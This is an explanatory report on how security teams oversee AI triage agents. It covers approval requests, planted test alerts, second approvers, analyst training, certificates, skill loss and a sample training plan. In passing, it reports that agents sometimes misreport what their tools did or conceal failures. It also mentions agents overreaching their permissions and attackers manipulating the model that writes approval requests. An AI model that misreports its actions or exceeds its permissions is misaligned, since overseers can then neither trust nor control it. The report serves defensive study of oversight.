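Suppose the shop's agent asks an analyst to approve "Run isolate_host on srv-014". The analyst may approve it without knowing that srv-014 runs the payment system. The analyst would face a different decision if the request for the same command read "Disconnect the payment server; customers can't pay until someone reconnects it".

People who get technical requests tend to look for familiar features. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 32% said they check which file a request names and 25% focus on the command or title. One interviewee had approved an action expecting one thing, then watched the agent do another. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that reviewers cannot safely rely on an agent's own account either, because agents sometimes misreport what their tools did or conceal failures.

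Software can translate technical requests into plain language, but it makes mistakes too. Yan built a translator in which an LLM reads a tool's name and description and labels what the tool can do, such as deleting or sending. In a simulation of "never" rules, it missed 14% of the tools the rules should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Passing uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The translator also labels only what a tool can do in general, so it can't distinguish a harmless use from a dangerous one.

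A security engineer can avoid much of this for the few most important actions. If the shop's agent has six ways to cut something off from the network, for example, the engineer can write the description of each by hand, and ordinary software can fill in the server-specific details from the shop's own records. The LLM, which an attacker may have manipulated, then doesn't write the request.

### Alerts that no reviewer sees

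Better requests and better-rested analysts don't help when an alert never reaches an analyst. If the agent passes on only the alerts it flags as suspicious, human reviewers can correct its false alarms but not its missed attacks. A manager who sees analysts overrule the agent several times a day could conclude that the checks work, even though the agent closes the alerts for every attack it misses without human review.

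Random checks rarely find missed attacks. If one of 9,880 closed alerts is a missed attack, an analyst who checks 100 at random has about a 1% chance of picking it (100 / 9,880), and may still fail to recognise it. For an even chance of picking it, the analyst would have to check 4,940 alerts.

Planted test alerts avoid this problem because the tester already knows the right answer. The tester takes the record of a past attack, changes the dates and machine names, and adds it to the day's alerts. The results show how often the agent and the reviewer each miss attacks, which the SOC might otherwise never learn. Suppose a SOC plants 200 attack alerts over a few months. The agent closes 10 and escalates 190, and analysts wrongly close 19 of those. The agent's miss rate is 5%, the analysts' is 10%, and together they miss 29 of the 200, or 14.5%.

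Some questions need only a modest number of planted alerts. At the costs assumed in the staffing example, an agent that misses more than about one attack alert in ten shouldn't close alerts without review. If the agent catches all 30 of 30 planted alerts, the 3/n rule from attack testing puts the upper bound on its miss rate at about 10%. To test analysts for automation bias, the tester can attach a false "harmless" verdict to some planted alerts and send them straight to the analysts, much as Bono did.

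Planted alerts have to be realistic, because analysts soon learn to spot tests by details such as an outdated software version. The tester needs a way to stop a response before anyone disconnects a working server. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. If a SOC punishes individual failures, its analysts will probably start escalating everything. Planted alerts cover only attacks that somebody has recorded or thought of. A few planted attacks a day may help reviewers stay attentive by making attacks less rare, but Bono's study measured the bias at one point in time and doesn't show whether regular testing reduces it.

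### Tested and untested remedies

An analyst who writes down a decision before seeing the AI agent's verdict has to notice when the two disagree. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors got the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both orders improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but this is little evidence of which order protects better against wrong advice.

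Bono's figures allow a rough estimate of how much hiding the agent's verdict could help analysts. Suppose an agent catches 80% of malicious emails and analysts review all the mail. If they see its verdicts, they catch 88% of the malicious emails it flagged and 54% of those it missed, or 81% overall (0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.54). If they judge the unflagged mail without seeing the verdict, they catch 83% of what the agent missed, which raises the total to 87%. They also raise more false alarms, because analysts without AI wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails, compared with 14% for those who saw the agent's correct verdict. It therefore makes sense to hide the verdict only for alerts where a missed attack would be very damaging.

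Experiments suggest that showing analysts an agent's reasons doesn't reliably help them notice bad ones. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In Bono's experiment, the false "not malicious" verdicts came with a justification adapted from a similar harmless email, and analysts still accepted almost half of these verdicts.

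Citations can mislead in the same way if readers accept them because they look right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and with an LLM, and the LLM raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians judged that a cited source supported the LLM's answer, they followed correct advice more often (77% versus 34%) but resisted wrong advice much less often (35% versus 92%). The physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have found a source convincing because they already believed the answer.

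Malamas and Koutras found that participants accepted assertively worded recommendations more readily than hedged ones, and some cited the tone as a reason. A SOC can ask its supplier to replace the confident prose with the log entries.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion in a working SOC that gathers evidence from several systems and drafts a report, but leaves the decision to the analyst. Analysts had spent much of their triage time on such lookups, so the companion makes checking faster. The draft could still influence their decisions. In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate had nearly as much weight in the experts' final answers as their own earlier estimates.

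**Fewer and clearer requests.** Reducing the number of requests may not help much on its own. In Yan's study, AI screening and written rules each cut requests by about 40% or more, but neither blocked more overreach than asking every time. The result might have differed in a longer session, with more time for fatigue to build up. The study didn't test the effect of clearer wording, because all participants saw the same descriptions. Its most useful result for a security team is that "never" rules worked whenever people were willing to set them. Managers can set these rules for analysts, so that no analyst can approve a forbidden action at the end of a long shift.

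**Rotation, breaks and deliberate friction.** Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating reviewers to protect their attention, training them to recognise fatigue, and building pauses into an agent's work at points where someone should think. They draw on decades of automation research, but their position paper doesn't measure how many errors these steps would prevent. Rotation is easy to try in a SOC that already works in shifts. Pauses need more care, because an "Are you sure?" prompt on every request gives reviewers another message to dismiss without thinking.

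**A second approver** might have halved the overreach that got through in Yan's study, from 40% to about 20%. This estimate from Yan's data assumes that two people like those asked to approve every action decide separately, and that both must agree. It is higher than the 16% you get by multiplying 40% by 40%, because people tend to be fooled by the same requests. For example, nearly everyone approved the call to the airport. In practice, the second person might also look less carefully if they know a colleague has already approved, so the request shouldn't show the first decision.

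Mitchell and colleagues observe that the person who oversees an agent is usually also the one who wants its work finished. A developer with a deadline today will be inclined to approve, and so will an analyst whose bonus depends on closing alerts. Someone outside the project who gains nothing from approval could decide on the riskiest actions, much as a second person signs off on large payments. None of the experiments described here tested this arrangement. The outsider would also know less about the task, and may have to ask the person who is in a hurry.

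### Whether human review is worth keeping

If people approve a large share of what they should refuse, one option is to end human review. Bono supports ending it for emails that AI judges harmless, which Microsoft's product closes without showing them to anyone, because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. This saves a lot of time. Analysts with AI found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it, or about three times as many under less favourable assumptions about the agent and the mail.

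But the same data show that reviewing the closed emails has some value. With an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails, analysts who see only the flagged ones catch 70% of all malicious emails. If they also review the rest, with the agent's verdicts showing, they catch the 81% calculated above. In a queue like Bono's, that means reading 25 emails instead of 5. A manager may reasonably decide against the extra reading for reported phishing, but a gain of 11 percentage points could well be worth it for alerts about administrators' accounts.

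A mediocre reviewer can also be worth the money when a mistake is expensive. In the earlier example, where a review costs $50 and a missed attack costs $500,000, a perfect reviewer is worth consulting about any alert with more than a 0.01% chance of being real. If the reviewer catches only 54% of attacks, as the misled analysts did, the threshold rises to about 0.019%. In Yan's study, lay people who spent eight seconds on each decision stopped 60% of the overreach. The AI screening model referred all seven overreaching actions to a person and blocked none itself.

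The objection is right about some reviews. If analysts tested with planted alerts approve nearly every bad request of a certain kind, their approval mainly causes delay and leaves someone to blame. The SOC can then forbid that action, replace it with a milder one that is easy to undo, or let the agent act alone within a fixed limit. Each option gives analysts more time for the alerts where they do catch errors.

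## How security staff are trained, and what is known about the results

What analysts have learned to check partly determines whether they notice an AI agent's mistakes. Security staff learn this at university, in short courses that often lead to a certificate, on practice ranges, in contests, or in supervised work with an AI tool. Universities and training companies publish a lot about what they teach, but much less about what people can do afterwards.

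### University programmes

The US National Security Agency (NSA) validates American university and college cybersecurity programmes that meet its requirements. In 2025 it extended validation to two kinds of programme that combine security with AI. SecureAI teaches students to protect AI systems, and AICyber teaches them to use AI in security work. Both came out of the CyberAI project, which the US National Science Foundation partly funds.

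*CyberAI*, by Kaza, Taylor and colleagues, describes the knowledge units that make up each programme. Each unit is a group of related topics with a list of what students should be able to do by the end.

| | SecureAI | AICyber |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation (7 units, the same for both) | Cybersecurity, IT systems, scripting and programming, mathematics, AI, machine learning, AI governance and law | As for SecureAI |
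| Core | Computer science, advanced mathematics for AI, securing the AI life cycle, machine learning algorithms, deep learning, adversarial learning | Basic networking, network defence, AI for security assessment |
| One option | Choosing and evaluating models, or managing AI risk | Defensive or offensive uses of AI |
| Total | 14 units | 11 units |

Judging by the unit titles, a SecureAI student can graduate without taking a unit on network defence, and an AICyber student can graduate without taking one on adversarial learning, which covers how attackers make models fail. The foundation units may cover some of the missing material. But a security operations centre that uses a triage agent needs staff who know both subjects, so an employer should ask graduates of either programme about the subject they may not have studied.

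Blair Taylor, one of the project's leaders, told NIST's July 2026 webinar that writing the units took only six months, while the paper she co-wrote says under five. Twelve experts from nine institutions led the work, more than 200 people contributed, and AI assistants helped to draft the learning outcomes. Sixteen institutions tried out the programmes from March to June 2025. The NSA's experts commented in August and September, and the project revised the units in 2026, so the first universities had built their programmes around a draft.

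By July 2026, twelve institutions had validated programmes, ten in AICyber and three in SecureAI. Old Dominion University in Virginia had both, and Kendall, writing for the university, reports that its AICyber programme is a bachelor's degree and its SecureAI programme a master's. AICyber was already more popular in the pilot, with 12 of the 16 applications. SecureAI needs more mathematics and more specialised laboratory work, which probably explains much of the difference. Kaza and colleagues warn that colleges with little money may struggle to offer exercises in attacking models, and that few teachers know both AI and cybersecurity.

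Under NCAE-C's *Program Validation Requirements and Application Process* (2024), a draft from the NSA's academic programme, a university seeking validation for a programme must submit course syllabuses, laboratory instructions, six samples of student work and assessment results. This evidence comes from the courses, so it can show that a university teaches and examines the material, but not whether its graduates later catch more attacks. Universities have to confirm every five years that their courses still match the units, and AI can change a lot in that time.

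### Courses and certificates

Short courses suit people who already work in security. The training company OffSec sells one for red teamers, which it describes in OffSec's *Introducing the AI Red Teaming Upskill Program* (2026). It has six stages:

1. Basic computing and cybersecurity
2. Attacks on web applications and the interfaces between programs
3. Cloud systems and other modern infrastructure
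4. Moving through a company's network and avoiding detection
5. Attacks on LLMs
6. Advanced AI red-teaming

A placement test determines where each learner starts. The learner then works through lessons and practical exercises, and can take a four-hour assessment at the end of a stage. OffSec considers someone who achieves at least 70% of the objectives ready to move on. The last stage ends with a practical exercise that combines what the learner has covered.

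Four of the six stages deal with ordinary systems, which fits the argument by Sinha and colleagues that attackers target the weakest part. The 70% threshold is harder to interpret, because if three of ten objectives involved prompt injection, a learner could fail all three and still pass. The stage assessments are also optional, so an employer would need to ask which ones an applicant took and which objectives they missed. OffSec's *Build Operational Resilience Through Cyber Workforce Readiness* describes similar paths, with the same threshold, for SOC analysts, incident responders and threat hunters.

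CompTIA, an American IT trade body, has offered the SecAI+ certificate since February 2026. Candidates have 60 minutes to answer up to 60 questions, some multiple-choice and some practical. They need a score of 600 on a scale from 100 to 900, which doesn't translate directly into a share of correct answers. According to a third-party study guide, SimeonOnSecurity's *CompTIA SecAI+ Course*, securing AI systems makes up 40% of the exam and AI-assisted security 24%, with the rest on basic concepts and governance. At about a minute per question, the exam can check whether a candidate recognises an attack, but it leaves no time for the hundreds of attempts a tester needs to estimate how often the attack works.

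ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors and managers, offers a certificate in managing AI security, the AAISM. The exam has 90 questions in three areas, with governance and programme management making up 31%. According to ISACA's *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management*, it is open only to people who already hold one of two established security certificates, the CISM or the CISSP. It therefore suits managers and CISOs better than testers who attack AI agents. GIAC, an affiliate of SANS, also issues security certificates to people who pass its exams.

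### Practice ranges, contests and supervised work

Learners on a practice range attack or defend a simulated network. A defender might receive a stream of alerts, search the logs, decide what to escalate and explain the decision to an instructor. Contests such as NeuroGrid set similar problems with a time limit. Ranges and contests both let people make mistakes without harming a real company.

Hack The Box, which runs such exercises, published data in May 2026 on more than 702,000 users. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI security training surges as prompt injection tops list* that prompt injection accounted for 29% of solved AI challenges, attacks on machine-learning models for 24% and hijacking AI agents for 12%. More than three-quarters of users in defensive jobs also trained in attack, and the completion rate for AI courses was 64%.

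These figures are good evidence that people want to learn about attacks on AI, but poor evidence of skill. A solved challenge shows only that someone made an attack work once, perhaps with hints or an AI assistant, and a completed course shows only that someone finished it. The shares also depend on how much the site offers on each subject. To measure learning, Hack The Box would have to give users comparable new problems before and after the training.

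In supervised work, a junior analyst handles real alerts with an AI tool while a senior colleague checks the decisions. This teaches the analyst what is normal in that organisation, which no public course can do. But working with an AI tool is not training by itself, because a junior who is expected to act on its output without fully understanding how the tool produced it learns to pass on the tool's answers. In a survey by ISC2 (2026), 24% of security professionals who use AI said their employers often or very often expect them to act on AI output without this understanding, and another 40% said sometimes.

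### Whether the training works

A useful test of training compares people's skills before and after it, or compares trained people with similar people who haven't had the training. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) summarises a randomised trial of this kind by Glas and colleagues. They redesigned a range exercise that a commercial SOC was using for its tier-1 analysts, adding structured feedback, step-by-step support and some competition, and assigned 144 students from two universities to the old or the new version. Both groups learned about the same amount, but the group using the new version took less time and liked it better.

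This result is useful to a manager who pays for training by the hour. However, the trial doesn't show how much either version helps, because it had no untrained group for comparison. The participants were students, and the trial measured their knowledge rather than how many attacks they later missed at work.

*EduSOC* (2026) describes a simulated SOC with AI incident responders. Its developers tested students' knowledge and confidence before and after they used it, and matched the before and after answers of 50 students. This kind of test can show whether students improve, but not whether a lecture of the same length would have helped them as much. Gains in confidence are also hard to interpret, because more confident students may check the AI's work less.

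*Toss If Perishable* (2026) reports on observations of SOC analysts at several stages of their careers. The researchers concluded from discussions with senior analysts that juniors lacked skills such as critical thinking, and they are building training scenarios around real SOC work to teach those skills. The discussions help identify what the training should contain, but they don't measure whether it improves junior analysts' skills. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* describes evaluating training away from the job it is supposed to change as a standing weakness of the field.

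None of these studies tested whether analysts got better at catching an AI agent's errors. In the trial with doctors, wrong advice still lowered scores after 20 hours of AI training, which is a reason not to assume that a course is enough. Bromiley, who teaches for SANS, also sees limits to what courses can do. He told Help Net Security that a classroom can teach how AI tools fail, what to verify before acting, and how to run a tool in parallel with existing methods until its weaknesses show, but not how much to doubt a given answer. He thinks people need many repetitions to learn that, in a place where mistakes do little harm.

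This is one instructor's experience, and he has a stake in courses. But a team can measure whether an analyst doubts the agent's verdicts to the right degree. Before checking each verdict, the analyst writes down the probability that it is wrong. The team then subtracts the outcome (1 if the verdict was wrong, 0 if it was right) from that probability, squares the difference, and averages the squares across all the verdicts. This average is called the Brier score, and lower is better.

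If 20 of an agent's 100 verdicts are wrong, an analyst who puts the chance of error at 0% for every verdict scores 0.20, where lower is better. An analyst who knows the agent's overall error rate and always writes 20% scores 0.16. A third analyst scores 0.12 by writing 60% for 20 verdicts, 12 of which are wrong, and 10% for the other 80, 8 of which are wrong. A lecture could lower an analyst's score from 0.20 to 0.16 by stating the error rate. Reaching 0.12 requires knowing which verdicts to doubt, which practice with feedback should help analysts learn.

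### How beginners learn when AI does the routine work

Junior analysts have traditionally learned to judge alerts by working through thousands of ordinary ones. AI triage agents now do much of that work, so the people who will later supervise those agents may get less practice.

In ISC2's 2026 survey, 56% of respondents said AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff over the past year, while 12% said it had increased it. In the same survey, 53% agreed that AI is creating new types of entry-level roles. Both can be true if there are fewer junior jobs and the remaining ones involve different work. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 52% said AI would reduce the need for entry-level staff and 31% expected new junior roles. The questions differ too much for a precise comparison, and both surveys asked for opinions and did not count vacancies.

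In a SANS and GIAC workforce survey, 16% of employers reported that AI had reduced headcount. Among organisations where roles had changed, 32% had cut security analyst roles, 26% had cut threat intelligence roles and 22% had cut incident response roles. These are shares of organisations, not of jobs. According to SC Media, a "reduction" could also be a hiring freeze or a change in the role.

The same employers are creating jobs such as AI security engineer and AI governance analyst, but these may not help beginners much. CompTIA recommends three to four years of IT experience, including about two in security, before taking its AI exam, and ISACA requires candidates for its certificate to already hold another one. If employers typically expect the same, the new jobs require considerably more experience or credentials than the ones that are disappearing.

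In ISC2's survey, 37% of respondents said AI had reduced hands-on learning in their workplace, and 36% said it hadn't. Experiments in other fields give a better idea of how AI assistance affects learning.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using a Python library that was new to all of them. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a 27-point quiz on the library, without AI.

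In Shen and Tamkin's study, an AI assistant didn't make programmers significantly faster, and those who used it learned less. Anthropic's summary reports average quiz scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points on the quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points but still large. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs most to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

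Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Four who kept asking it to fix or check their code scored lowest, averaging 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as the people without AI, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may simply have asked better questions.

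Results from other studies are more consistent on this pattern than on the overall effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they worked without it. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

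*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, found a smaller difference. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, so the comparison doesn't show that the help caused the difference.

Shen and Tamkin's experiment is the most relevant to a SOC because it tested adults learning a professional skill and measured whether they could find errors. However, the programming task differs from alert triage. The programmers also had only about half an hour with the library and took the quiz immediately afterwards, so the study can't show what happens over a year of daily work. The evidence supports letting juniors use AI for explanations, not banning it from training, but it is a reason to be careful about letting AI make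 their decisions.

### Unaided practice and its cost

Experienced analysts can also lose skills. Mitchell and colleagues trace this concern to a 1983 paper by Bainbridge on the "irony of automation". As a machine does more, its operators get less practice, so they are less prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to set up routines that preserve these skills. Regular practice without AI is the obvious one, though their paper doesn't measure how much people need.

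Not every skill is worth preserving. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because AI or a web search can easily correct syntax errors. For the same reason, an analyst needn't practise remembering the exact commands for a SIEM search. But deciding whether the search results rule out an attack is worth practising as long as people have to catch the agent's mistakes. A team also needs someone who can do this when the agent is unavailable, for instance because its provider has withdrawn the model.

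Two hours of unaided practice a week takes up 5% of an analyst's 40-hour week. For five analysts, that is ten hours a week, enough time for 30 alert reviews at 20 minutes each. The team should use old alerts with known outcomes. Practising on live alerts would save some of the time but make the work less accurate whenever the agent is more accurate than the analyst, as it was with most of the harmless emails in Bono's experiment.

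The manager should also switch the AI off instead of asking people not to use it. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In another pilot, about a quarter did so despite an explicit warning. The participants were paid online workers, and a SOC's staff may behave better, but analysts who are behind with their work have a similar reason to choose the fastest method.

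### A one-year plan for a team of ten

In this illustrative plan, a team of ten has five analysts (two of them juniors), two red teamers, two security engineers and a manager. Each person gets two hours a week for practice, which adds up to 920 hours over 46 working weeks, or half of one full-time job. Any course fees are extra.

| Role | Practice during the year | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
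| Analysts | Triage old alerts without the agent, then compare decisions with its verdicts | 60 old alerts with the agent's verdicts showing; 20 are attacks with a false "harmless" verdict, 10 are attacks with a correct one and 30 are harmless | Wrongly close at most 6 of the 20 mislabelled attacks and 1 of the other 10; escalate at most 10 of the 30 harmless alerts |
| Red teamers | Do exercises on attacking LLMs and ordinary software; attack a copy of the team's agent every quarter | A copy of the agent with a prompt injection that works in about 5% of attempts and a flaw in the software around it | Find both, and estimate the injection's success rate with a 95% confidence interval no more than 5 points wide |
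| Engineers | Limit the agent's permissions, record its actions and practise shutting it down | An examiner replaces the agent's output with 20 forbidden and 20 permitted commands | Block all 20 forbidden commands, let at least 19 permitted ones through and have a record of all 40 |
| Manager | Review the agent's permissions and error rates every quarter; assign someone to stop it on every shift | An exercise at night in which a copy of the agent starts locking the wrong accounts | The night staff stop it within 15 minutes without having to ask for permission |

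Everyone takes the tests in the first two months, so that the team knows what training it needs before it buys a course. For example, a red teamer who finds the software flaw but not the injection can skip the early stages of a programme like OffSec's. The team practises for the next eight months, and everyone takes a new version of the tests in the last two.

The two juniors need extra help. For the first ten alerts of each day, they write down a decision and a reason before they see the agent's verdict. Once a week, a senior analyst reviews the cases where they disagreed with the agent, and a few where they agreed, in case the junior and the agent were both wrong. The juniors can ask an AI model to explain an unfamiliar log entry, but not to decide whether to close the alert.

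The pass mark for analysts is based on Bono's experiment, in which analysts missed 17% of attacks when working without AI and 46% when the AI wrongly called the attack harmless. In the part of the test with 20 mislabelled attacks, analysts may miss up to six. An analyst who misses 17% would pass this part about 96% of the time, and one who misses 46% would pass about 11% of the time. A limit of four would fail nearly all of the weaker analysts, but also about a quarter of the good ones. The test also limits how many harmless alerts analysts can escalate, because otherwise they could pass by escalating everything. The agent is wrong far more often in this test than it should be in daily work, so analysts may be more suspicious than usual and score better than they would on the job.

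A team this small can't learn much about whether its training worked. The five analysts together judge 100 mislabelled attacks at the start and 100 at the end. If they miss 46% at first and 30% a year later, the improvement is 16 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 29. The true uncertainty is larger, because several analysts tend to misjudge the same alerts. The analysts might also have improved from another year in the job, even without the plan.

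A training company could answer the question much better. If it had 100 customers of this size, it could pick 50 at random to start the course now and have the others start six months later. It could then test the analysts at all 100 companies just before the second group started, and compare the two groups' scores to see how much the course had helped. Every customer would still get the training it paid for.
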